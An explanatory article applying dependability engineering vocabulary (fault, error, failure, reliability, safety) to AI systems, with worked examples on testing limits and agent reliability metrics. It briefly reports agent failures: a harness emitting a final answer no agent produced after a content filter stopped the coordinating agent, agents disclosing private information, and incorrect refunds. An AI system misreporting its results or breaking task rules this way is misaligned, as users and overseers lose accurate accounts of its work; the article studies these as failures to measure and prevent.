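# Dependability, safety, security, trust and trustworthiness: what the terms mean for AI systems

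## What vocabulary did dependability engineering settle on?

Dependability is a computer system's ability to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Engineers who build controls for aircraft, nuclear plants and radiation therapy machines use it as the general term covering narrower ones such as reliability, availability and safety, and they have worked out how it relates to security and trust. People who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems use the same words, often more loosely. But a claim that a system is safe needs different evidence from a claim that it is reliable or secure, and nobody can judge the evidence until the claim has a fixed meaning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the most influential version of the engineers' definitions.

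### From the joint committee to the 2004 paper

Shrivastava (1985), in the *Introduction* to *Reliable Computer Systems*, observed that people use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably to indicate that something is wrong, and that any discussion of fault tolerance needs more precision. For example, if one team counts every corrupted memory cell as a failure and another counts only wrong results that reach a customer, nobody can compare their failure rates.

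The techniques came well before the terminology. Builders of the first electronic computers had to work with unreliable parts, so they ran circuits in duplicate, took votes among three copies and added error-correcting codes. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* traces the separate lines of work that followed on redundant hardware, the mathematics of reliability and software that could keep working despite its bugs. In 1980 the fault-tolerant computing committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Seven position papers followed at a symposium in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie, an engineer at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, presented a synthesis in 1985.

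*Dependability* (Laprie, 1992) turned the synthesis into a book, with a 34-page English text, a glossary, and translations into French, German, Italian and Japanese. Its main additions were security, as an attribute of dependability, and malicious faults, which someone introduces deliberately to cause harm. Both additions reflected a change in two professions: dependability engineers had realized that accidents, their main concern, were only part of the problem, and security specialists, who had concentrated on keeping secrets, now saw that they also had to stop attackers from altering systems or shutting them down. Later work by the same circle split security into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

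The 2004 paper, published in the first issue of a journal on dependable and secure computing, brought these strands together. Its fourth author, Carl Landwehr, had earlier classified the security flaws found in programs. Its authors offered it as a minimum consensus and said they were interested in words only as unambiguous labels for concepts. In his later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie described the terminology as widely accepted internationally. He was its leading advocate, but researchers outside his circle still use it, including some who study AI agents.

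### System, function and service

A *system* is an entity that interacts with other entities, such as hardware, software, people or the physical world. Those other entities make up its *environment*, and the *boundary* separates the system from its environment. A system consists of components, each of which is also a system. Analysts stop subdividing when they have no reason to look inside a component. For example, a car, its braking controller and a chip in that controller are all systems, each with its own boundary.

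The *function* of a system is what people intend it to do, and the *functional specification* describes that function. The *service* is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A user is any other system, whether a person or a machine, that receives the service. Users perceive only what crosses the service interface, the part of the boundary where the system delivers the service. Everything else belongs to the system's internal state.

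Avižienis and colleagues judge service against the system's function rather than its specification, because the specification may be wrong. Suppose the specification for a pedestrian detector covers adults and children on foot but omits people in wheelchairs. A detector that does not detect a wheelchair user then complies with its specification but still fails, and the failure exposes a fault in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that whether a failure has occurred can therefore be a matter of judgement and dispute, and that people may recognise a failure only from its results.

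For AI, the first practical difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that they often don't clearly distinguish models from systems. It proposes that, for current neural networks, a *machine-learning model* consists of an architecture and its trained parameters, while an *AI system* adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A *language model* is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text to predict and so generate text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an *AI agent* as a model plus a "harness", the software that assembles the model's input, calls tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. According to *The 2026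 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents differ from earlier generative models because they can act, directly affecting their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

Where investigators draw the system boundary can affect whether they find the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then put out a final answer that no agent had produced. The user receives that answer as part of the service, but an investigator who draws the boundary around the language model alone will not find the mistake in the model's outputs. The count of 26 came from a plain text search, so it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the logs.

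### From fault to error to failure

A *failure* occurs when delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Failures happen at the service interface, where users can notice them, while errors may stay inside the system for a long time without doing harm.

Three processes connect the terms. *Activation* turns a fault into an error. A bug in a rarely used routine is dormant until some input calls the routine, and at that point it becomes active and leaves a wrong value in memory. *Propagation* carries the error onwards, as the computation uses the wrong value to produce other wrong values. If one of them reaches the service interface and alters the service, the system fails. *Causation* is the step from that failure to a fault in something else, either the larger system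 that contains the failed component or another system that was relying on it. The sequence can then start again:

fault → error → failure → fault → error → failure → …

*A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) traces this "fundamental chain" to Laprie's paper of 1985.

A fault does not always lead to a failure. It may stay dormant for the whole life of a system. If it does cause an error, later computation may overwrite the error before anything uses it, or a redundant component may supply the right value instead. The arrows therefore mean "can cause". One fault may also lead to many errors before any failure occurs.

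One system's failure can become another system's fault because the definitions depend on where the system boundary is drawn. When component A sends a wrong result to component B, A has failed because its service is incorrect. The wrong result then causes an error in B's state. Because it came from outside B's boundary, the taxonomy calls it an *external fault* for B. Whether it does damage also depends on B. If B accepts any input without checking, that weakness is an internal fault. Avižienis and colleagues call it a *vulnerability*, whether the external fault that exploits it is an accident or an attack.

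Avižienis and colleagues write in their earlier report that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion", since the search for causes could always go further back. For example, a programmer may have made a mistake because the instructions were unclear, and they were unclear because the schedule was tight. Investigators stop at the cause that matters for their purpose, so a repair engineer may stop at a different cause than a developer would. This is why a fault is defined as a judged or supposed cause.

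### A missed pedestrian

Suppose a car has a camera, a perception component that finds people in the images, and a braking system that acts on the component's output. The developers trained the perception model on photographs labelled by human annotators, who marked many pictures of people under umbrellas as background.

The mislabelled images are the fault. Training carries their effect into the model's parameters, where it can lie dormant through months of dry weather. When a person with an umbrella steps into the road one evening, the image activates the fault, and the model computes a higher score for "background" than for "person". This wrong internal classification is the error. The error may disappear while it is still inside the component. If the component combines several frames before it reports, and the next frames show the person clearly, the report will be correct and no failure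 will follow. If the error persists, the perception component fails when it sends the braking system a list of objects that omits the pedestrian.

The braking system has no defect at this point, but the incomplete list it receives is an external fault. That fault puts the system's own state in error, because the system now represents the road as empty. Unless another source corrects the error, the system does not brake. This is a failure of the braking function, and it may be catastrophic for the car as a whole.

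Whether the fault lies in the photographs or in the parameters depends on which system one examines. For an engineer who inspects the finished component, the parameters contain the fault, much as a program contains a wrong instruction that a programmer typed. The team that runs the training process would instead correct the labels. In either case, the program code may be flawless. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) notes that neural networks in general can depart from their expected behaviour despite bug-free code, because of badly chosen learning settings or an unrepresentative training set.

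*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of a safety standard for car electronics and software, accepts that machine learning brings its own kinds of fault, in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. But it argues that the resulting failures are familiar, because such a fault can only make the component give an incorrect output for some input, which is the form most software failures take. The argument is persuasive for a detector, which only returns an output, but it covers less of an agent's behaviour. An agent can disclose private information while working towards a correct final answer, which Wang and colleagues still count as a safety failure.

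The word "error" regularly causes confusion because machine-learning researchers use "error rate" to mean the share of outputs that are wrong. In the dependability vocabulary, a wrong output is a failure of the component that produced it, and an error is a wrong state inside that component. A detector with a machine-learning error rate of 2 per cent therefore fails on 2 per cent of its inputs. The error rate gives no information about how often its internal state was wrong without affecting the output.

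### The six attributes

Engineers divide dependability into attributes so that the buyer of a system can state which ones matter and how much of each is enough. The table is based on the 2004 paper.

| Attribute | Definition | Part of dependability? | Part of security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | Yes | Yes, for authorised actions only |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Yes | No |
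| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Yes | No |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations of the system | Yes | Yes, with "improper" meaning "unauthorised" |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | No | Yes |

Sources differ on the last row. The 2004 paper lists five attributes under dependability and adds confidentiality when it turns to security. The earlier report put all six under dependability. So do Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's conference slides in *Dependability and its Threats*, which treat security as three of the six taken with respect to authorised actions. The choice matters little. The 2004 paper cautions that its diagram of the two fields shows where each puts most of its effort, and that security developers do care about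 maintainability.

Newcomers most often confuse availability with reliability. Engineers measure reliability by how long a system runs before it fails, and availability by the share of time in which it delivers correct service. A server that drops out for one second in every hour is available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, yet it never completes a task that needs two uninterrupted hours. In Laprie's slides, an availability of 99.9 per cent corresponds to an outage of 8 hours and 46 minutes a year, and 99.999 per cent to about five minutes. They measure maintainability by how quickly service returns after a failure. Safety and security each need a longer explanation, because the evidence for them differs in kind from a count of failures.

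All six attributes are matters of degree. Faults are unavoidable, so no system is completely available, reliable, safe or secure, and a specification has to state how frequent and severe failures may be. The attributes also conflict. A car that stops whenever its camera image is unclear protects pedestrians but strands its passengers. Wang and colleagues give this conflict as their reason for measuring an agent's attributes separately, since stopping can keep a run safe but prevent the agent from finishing. They reserve *dependability* for the whole set of attributes and *reliability* for the single attribute, and note that papers on agents tend to use "reliability" for both.

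Other familiar words refer to special cases of dependability. *Robustness*, for instance, is dependability with respect to external faults, so a braking system that copes with an incomplete list from the camera is robust in this sense.

### The four means

Avižienis and colleagues sort the methods for achieving all this into four groups:

- *Fault prevention* keeps faults from entering the system.
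- *Fault tolerance* avoids failures although faults are present.
- *Fault removal* reduces the number and severity of faults.
- *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults there are, how many will appear and what they are likely to cause.

Fault prevention and fault tolerance enable a system to deliver service that people can trust. Fault removal and fault forecasting give people grounds for confidence that it can do so. The word "justifiably" in the definition of dependability refers to these grounds. None of the four methods is ever complete, so engineers need to combine them.

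For the pedestrian detector, prevention would begin with clear instructions to the annotators about umbrellas, and perhaps with two annotators for every image. Removal has three steps: verification, which checks whether the system has the required properties; diagnosis, which finds the fault that caused any violation; and correction. Here testers would find that the model misses people in the rain, trace the misses to the labels, correct the labels and retrain the model. They would then have to repeat the verification, because a correction can introduce new faults and retraining may change the model in other ways.

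Tolerance usually depends on redundancy, and the kind of redundancy has to match the kind of fault. Identical copies of a component protect against random hardware failures, but not against a design fault that the same input triggers every time. Two copies of the perception model have the same parameters, so both would miss the same umbrella. For such faults, the second channel needs a separate design, such as a radar with its own software. In 1834, Dionysius Lardner made a similar recommendation when writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine: separate and independent human computers should repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods.

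A system with no second channel to mask a fault has to detect the error and then recover from it. *Rollback* returns the system to a saved earlier state, *rollforward* moves it to a new state without the error, and *compensation* uses redundant information to correct the error. Wang and colleagues looked for these steps in 95 failed runs of AI agents. In 31 per cent of the runs, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed it from the agent's state. Rollback would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after rollback. A separate instance of a language model annotated each run, so these figures are less reliable than the text search for the harness fault. They are consistent with the older rule that recovery fails if it leaves the fault in place to be activated again.

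Forecasting turns test results and operating records into estimates, and with learned components the test data can contain faults too. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) deals with structured arguments that a component is safe enough. It defines the probability of a labelling fault as the chance that the label on a random data point differs from the one that the component's purpose requires. The paper cautiously assumes that wherever a label is wrong, the component failed dangerously and the test counted the result as a success. On that assumption, the probability of failure is the observed failure rate plus the rate of wrong labels. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand test images, and five labels in a thousand are wrong, the estimated failure rate is six in a thousand, rather than the one in a thousand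 observed in the test.

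## When does a system count as dependable?

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. The alternative, new in 2004, is the ability to avoid service failures that are "more frequent and more severe than ...".

The original definition requires trust to be justified but gives no criterion for deciding whether a particular system qualifies. Under the alternative definition, the system's specification limits how often and how severely it may fail, for given classes of faults and a given environment. Anyone can then compare the system's record with those limits. The specification may also leave out an attribute that nobody needs, such as confidentiality for a public weather display.

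Read literally, "more frequent and more severe" would allow a system that fails rarely but catastrophically to count as dependable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the wording is "too frequent or too severe", which is the sensible reading.

A *service failure* is any single departure from correct service. A *dependability failure* occurs when the service failures over a period exceed the limits on frequency or severity. Suppose the specification for a car's emergency braking allows one needless stop in 10,000 kilometres and no collisions that braking could have prevented. One needless stop in that distance is a service failure, but the system is still dependable. Three needless stops would be a dependability failure because they are too frequent, and one preventable collision would be a dependability failure because it is too severe.

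A system can stay within its limits even if nobody had good reason to expect it to. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers sometimes cannot build a system that meets the strictest requirements, and more often cannot demonstrate that they have built one. The second definition requires only that a system stay within its limits, but the first also requires this demonstration.

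### The definition in international standards

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines dependability as the "ability to perform as and when required". The wording is the same as in 2015, but the explanatory notes have changed.

The 2015 entry, now marked obsolete, described dependability as a collective term for "time-related quality characteristics". It listed availability, reliability, recovery and maintenance, and included safety and security only "in some cases". The IEC published a new version in June 2024. Its notes name reliability, maintainability and supportability as the core attributes and treat availability as their result. They also call an item dependable when there is "justified confidence" that it operates as desired and meets the expectations its stakeholders agreed on. This brings the standard closer to the first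 of the 2004 definitions. Dependability still includes or overlaps with safety, security and integrity only in some cases.

The remaining difference is mainly one of emphasis, but it affects what people measure. The second 2004 definition makes severity a separate criterion. Suppose a railway signalling computer is out of service for only a few minutes a year, but once a year it shows a green light when the track ahead is occupied. It falls short of the IEC definition too, because it does not perform as required. But an engineer who records only time-related characteristics would rate the system as excellent, because the false green light lasts only a few seconds.

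### Availability and reliability in numbers

A system can also do well on one of the two main time-related attributes, availability and reliability, and badly on the other. Availability is the average working time between failures, divided by that time plus the average repair time. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure for a given time interval under given conditions, where the interval may be in hours, operating cycles or distance travelled. If failures occur at a constant average rate, with a mean of T hours between them, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−t/T).

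The table applies both formulas to the server that drops out for a second every hour (system A) and to an imaginary system with the opposite weakness (system B).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average working time before a failure | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
| Average time to repair | 1 second | 100 hours |
| Availability | 3,600 / 3,601 = 99.97% | 1,000 / 1,100 = 91% |
| Chance of ten hours without failure | e^(−10) = 0.005% | e^(−0.01) = 99% |

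System A suits someone who looks up a web page and can try again a second later, but it would hardly ever finish a ten-hour computation. System B would almost certainly finish one if it is working at the start. A user who arrives at a random moment has a 90 per cent chance of finding B working and then getting ten uninterrupted hours. Cutting B's repair time from 100 hours to one would raise its availability to 99.9 per cent but would not change its reliability.

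The distribution of downtime matters even when availability is fixed. Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* considers a flight control system with an availability of 99.999 per cent, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A single five-minute outage could be catastrophic, whereas a million outages of 316 microseconds each might go unnoticed. For air traffic control, by contrast, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones, and that some kinds of incorrect output may be worse than either.

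They therefore match the measure to the use. They recommend the failure rate for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when another system goes wrong, so the relevant measure is the probability that it fails when needed. Availability suits an airline's reservation system, where the loss grows with the length of the outage. Flight control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more informative than a rate per hour.

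### What testing alone can show

For the most critical systems, engineers cannot feasibly check that a system meets its chosen limit by running it and counting failures. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why in *Assurance of AI Systems* (2024), a report that applies dependability engineering to AI. Rules for commercial aircraft require that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. This life may come to a billion flights, so the tolerable rate is about one failure in a billion hours. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

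Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it survives n hours is then e^(−λn). A tester who knows nothing else about the system might start with a *flat prior*, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, high values of λ have become implausible, because the system would probably have failed already. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, now gives the possible rates a probability density of n·e^(−λn). Averaging the chance of surviving another m hours over this density gives a simple result:

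P(m more hours without failure) = n / (n + m)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99 per cent chance of running ten more hours without one, a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of running another million. In general, a system has even odds of running without failure for only as long as it already has. To get even odds of a billion hours, testers would need a billion failure-free hours, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, the test would still take more than a century.

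One can object to the flat prior because nobody is completely ignorant about a system they are testing. Littlewood and Strigini reply that other ways of representing ignorance, and statistical methods that use no prior, generally give answers within a factor of ten, which still leaves a gap of several factors of ten.

The calculation also assumes that no failure occurs during the test. When one does, the developers look for the fault and correct it, but the correction may introduce another fault, and only further running can show that it did not. The returns from this process diminish because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini report that, for a military-style command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimated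 mean at that point. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

Testing is difficult even for a more modest target, such as one failure in 1,000 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby list several conditions for a valid estimate. The tests have to be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. The *test oracle*, which decides whether each result is correct, must be right. The future also has to resemble the past, which a software update or a change in users' habits can prevent.

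How much dependability engineers can demonstrate varies with the system, the evidence and the confidence they want, so there is no universal numerical limit. Littlewood and Strigini complained in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that even sympathetic readers had attributed such a limit to them. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, doubts about the simulator and the oracle become more important than doubts about the sample size.

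### How knowledge of the design helps

The formula n/(n + m) applies when a tester has no information besides the test results. Engineers who certify aircraft software have also examined the requirements, the design and the code. If that work gives them good reason to think the software contains no faults, a feasible amount of testing can provide the remaining evidence needed to call it dependable.

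*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines the two kinds of evidence. The engineers state only how confident they are that the system is free of faults. In case it does contain faults, the method assumes the failure rate that would be worst for the prediction. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system is fault-free. After n hours of testing without failure, they can expect another 10n hours without failure.

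The most damaging fault causes a failure about once in 4n hours. A fault that causes failures much more often would have appeared in the test, and one that hardly ever causes a failure will do little harm afterwards. The most damaging fault has a 78 per cent chance of staying hidden during the test and a 91 per cent chance of causing a failure in the next 10n hours. Even in this worst case, engineers who start with 95 per cent confidence end up with a 96 per cent chance of 10n more failure-free hours, and those who start with 50 per cent confidence end up with about 60 per cent. A tester with the flat prior gets 9 per cent.

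Nearly all of the final confidence therefore comes from examining the design, and the test adds a little. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 conclusion that an observer has to begin with very strong beliefs to end with strong ones. They doubted that a good development method could justify such beliefs. Even if a method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, the probability that it succeeds in the eleventh is only 11/12 for engineers who knew nothing about it beforehand. By 2011 they put more weight on the distinction, which conservative Bayesian inference uses, between evidence that software may be free of faults and evidence that its failure rate is below a particular number. Careful development and proof provide only the first kind.

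*Bootstrapping* further reduces the amount of testing needed. A manufacturer does not need confidence in a billion hours on the first day, because only a few aircraft will be flying in the first year. If they will fly 100,000 hours in total, the tenfold gain means that 10,000 hours of testing are enough. If the first year passes without failure, it then supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second year. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, accepts this procedure when it starts from a justified prior, but objects when it relies on accumulated experience alone. He also points out that the procedure exposes early passengers to a higher risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the early risk is still within the tolerable range.

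Aviation's safety record gives some support to the idea that examining a design can justify high confidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents that engineering did cause to faults in the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. It is therefore possible to be highly confident that software meets its specification, but that confidence does not protect anyone if the specification omits a hazard.

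### Can anyone have such confidence in a learned model?

Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can at present justify confidence in a learned model by explaining how it works. In conventional software, an engineer can explain why each part of the program is there and what it does in every case. The developers of a learned model choose an architecture and a set of examples, and training sets the parameters, which may number in the billions. The developers hope that a model that works on the examples will also work on similar cases, but they have no strong method to guarantee it. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby add that tests can cover only a fraction of the possible inputs in any feasible time. Without an understanding of the model's internal operation, a tester has to start from a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before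 testing.

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the probability that a system has no faults. For many models this probability is known to be zero, which is worse than not knowing it, because no amount of examination can raise it. A pedestrian detector that misses 2 per cent of the people in its test images, for example, certainly has faults.

Their solution is to look for confidence elsewhere in the system. A conventional component, which engineers can examine in the usual way, checks what the learned component does and overrides it when necessary. For example, a learned model may fly an unmanned aircraft while ordinary navigation software keeps it inside a permitted area. The claim that the aircraft stays in that area then depends on the navigation software, in which engineers can have strong prior confidence. This works less well for a self-driving car, because a component that checks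 for pedestrians has to perceive them, and developers needed machine learning for perception in the first place.

Other researchers expect to get the missing confidence from the model itself. One route is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons. If this work allowed an engineer to explain why a model gives the right output in all relevant cases, it would supply the knowledge that the flat prior lacks. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the progress but consider it well short of the understanding that assurance requires. Their objection would no longer apply if the explanations became complete enough. Explaining some of a model's concepts still helps engineers find faults, but it cannot rule out faults in the unexplained parts.

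Supporters of "Guaranteed Safe" AI propose writing a mathematical specification of safe behaviour and a model of the world in which the system acts, then using a verifier to show that the system's behaviour meets the specification. They aim for a high-assurance quantitative guarantee that would not depend on extrapolating from a sample of tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative and make two main objections. First, existing formal methods can verify small neural networks, but not networks of the size that developers now use, which also lack formal specifications. Second, the proposal's three components correspond to only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. The missing steps include searching for hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with all of them, which is where aviation has had its failures. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier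 raised a related difficulty, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. The second objection and the problem with descriptions would remain even if verifiers could handle the largest networks.

Formal methods can already avoid the problem of scale when they are used to check a program written by a language model, rather than the model itself. A separate tool can sometimes prove that the program meets its specification, which supports confidence in that program without requiring anyone to understand the model. But few of the tasks people want AI systems to do can be specified precisely enough for such a proof.

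### Measurements of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt so far to measure agents by engineering standards, and their results show how far agents are from the levels discussed above. They observe that most benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent completes, usually from one run. Of two agents with the same score, one may always fail on the same 40 per cent of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on a different 40 per cent each time.

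The researchers used two sets of tasks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

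Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with the randomness of the model's outputs set to zero where it could be adjusted. Other tests used five rewordings of the instructions, tools that failed with a probability of 20 per cent, and changes to the format of the data that the tools returned. After each task the agent rated its confidence in its result, and a language model searched the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

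From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- *Robustness* is the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase a request.
- *Predictability* depends on whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures.
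- *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the consequences are.

The metric for consistent outcomes, for example, gives an agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task a score of (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability. It therefore differs from reliability in the sense of the 2004 paper, which is continuity of *correct* service. With only five attempts, an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2 rather than zero, so low scores look slightly better than they should.

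Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy over 24 months of model releases but only small gains in overall reliability, which were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models: agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several did markedly worse when a request was reworded. Models' stated confidence came to match their average success rates more closely, but on GAIA recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

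The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, that the language model judging safety may make mistakes, and that the choice and weighting of the metrics are partly subjective. The results also depend heavily on the test oracle, as the faulty τ-bench tasks show. When the researchers compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, the agents were more accurate on the sound ones and their confidence matched their success more closely, so some of the apparent overconfidence had come from wrong answer keys.

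Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as a working substitute for the classical measure of reliability while researchers develop the formal basis. The classical measure is the probability that a system operates without failure for a given period under given conditions. They argue that it requires three things that agents lack. The first is an agreed definition of failure, since an agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps. The second is a known range of tasks and web pages, without which a tester cannot draw a representative sample. The third is stability, since the conditions of use keep changing, as do the tools and data around the agent.

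The sample sizes alone rule out a strong claim. Five attempts at each of 165 tasks make 825 runs. If an agent had succeeded in every run, and the runs had been independent and representative, a flat prior on its success rate would give even odds that about the next 826 runs would all succeed too. That would support a target of roughly one failure in 1,000 tasks, which Bloomfield and Rushby class as weak assurance. The actual evidence is weaker, because the runs repeat the same tasks and so are not independent, and because the agents failed in some of them.

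Whether such a record is acceptable depends on the use, as in the second definition of dependability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks, and fails unpredictably on the others, may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but should not be left to act alone. If its failures are independent, it has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

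## Can a system be reliable and still unsafe?

A system can be reliable and still unsafe, because reliability is how long it keeps delivering correct service, while safety depends on the harm that comes from using it. Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks. Its success rate is the same whether it fails the other 10 per cent by leaving a form half filled in or by wiping a customer's records. A claim of safety therefore needs evidence about consequences, which depend on the system's surroundings as well as on the system.

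### Two definitions of safety

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. They call a failure catastrophic if its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or too grave to compare with that benefit, and minor if the harm and benefit are of similar size. Developers define the severity levels in between for each application, and generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level.

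Classic definitions in safety engineering start from risk instead. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He refers to risk because complex technologies are rarely free of all harm, and he cites William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk.

The two definitions usually agree. An airliner with a tiny probability of crashing counts as safe under both, because Avižienis and colleagues treat all their attributes as matters of degree. The definitions differ on frequent harm of moderate severity. Suppose a warehouse robot bruises a worker's hand every week. None of these injuries is catastrophic, so the robot is safe by the 2004 definition. By Habli's definition, it is unsafe if the risk of a bruised hand is unacceptable. The difference matters for AI because a chatbot with millions of users can cause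 many small harms that add up to a great deal.

The risk-based definition leaves open who decides what is acceptable. The warehouse owner may find bruises acceptable when the workers do not. Habli considers this a social question rather than a technical one, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision.

It also leaves open what counts as harm. Safety engineers traditionally counted physical injury and property damage, and have more recently added psychological and environmental harm. Some writers on AI also include discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this widening has both benefits and drawbacks, but do not decide whether it is progress. An assessor has to decide which harms count before collecting evidence.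 Tests showing that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon cannot support a safety claim that also covers discrimination.

### Hazard, severity and risk

Bloomfield and Rushby define a *hazard* as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the word to any condition that can lead to harm, and assesses the risk afterwards. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be. *Risk* combines severity with probability or frequency, and engineers usually multiply the two.

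Suppose a train's emergency brake makes a standing passenger fall ten times a year, and a defective signal causes a collision once in a hundred years. If a collision does a thousand times as much harm as a fall, the two hazards carry the same risk:

falls: 10 a year × 1 = 10

collisions: 0.01 a year × 1,000 = 10

People may still accept the falls but not the collisions. The multiplication only makes the hazards comparable, and its inputs may be little better than guesses. For AI, Habli mentions uncertainty about the quality of the training data and about how users will actually treat the system.

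In Khlaaf's example for language models, the hazard is that a model completes text in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit particular groups. She rates the severity as critical because the text could incite violence or lead to discrimination that injures several people. She puts the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten, but these figures are only illustrative. Khlaaf considers measuring such probabilities an open problem, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

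A hazard does not always lead to harm. In one of Habli's examples, a car misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the bend ahead, the other traffic and the driver's reaction. Engineers looking for hazards therefore have to study the road as well as the car.

### Four combinations

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A train that keeps to its timetable and stops at every red signal | A dosing program that follows a wrong specification exactly |
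| **Unreliable** | A train that halts at every doubt | A dosing program that loses track of the doses it has given and sometimes repeats one |

If the train that halts whenever its sensors leave any doubt about the track does so on average once every ten kilometres, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a 50-kilometre journey without a halt. A halt on a clear track is a failure, since the train's function is to carry passengers, but it is a minor one that delays them by a few minutes.

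Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the dosing program's specification gives it as 1 because of a misplaced decimal point. A 20-kilogram child then receives 20 milligrams instead of 2. The program never crashes, and it passes every test that compares its output with the specification. Passing more tests of this kind would only strengthen the evidence that the program will keep giving ten times the correct dose.

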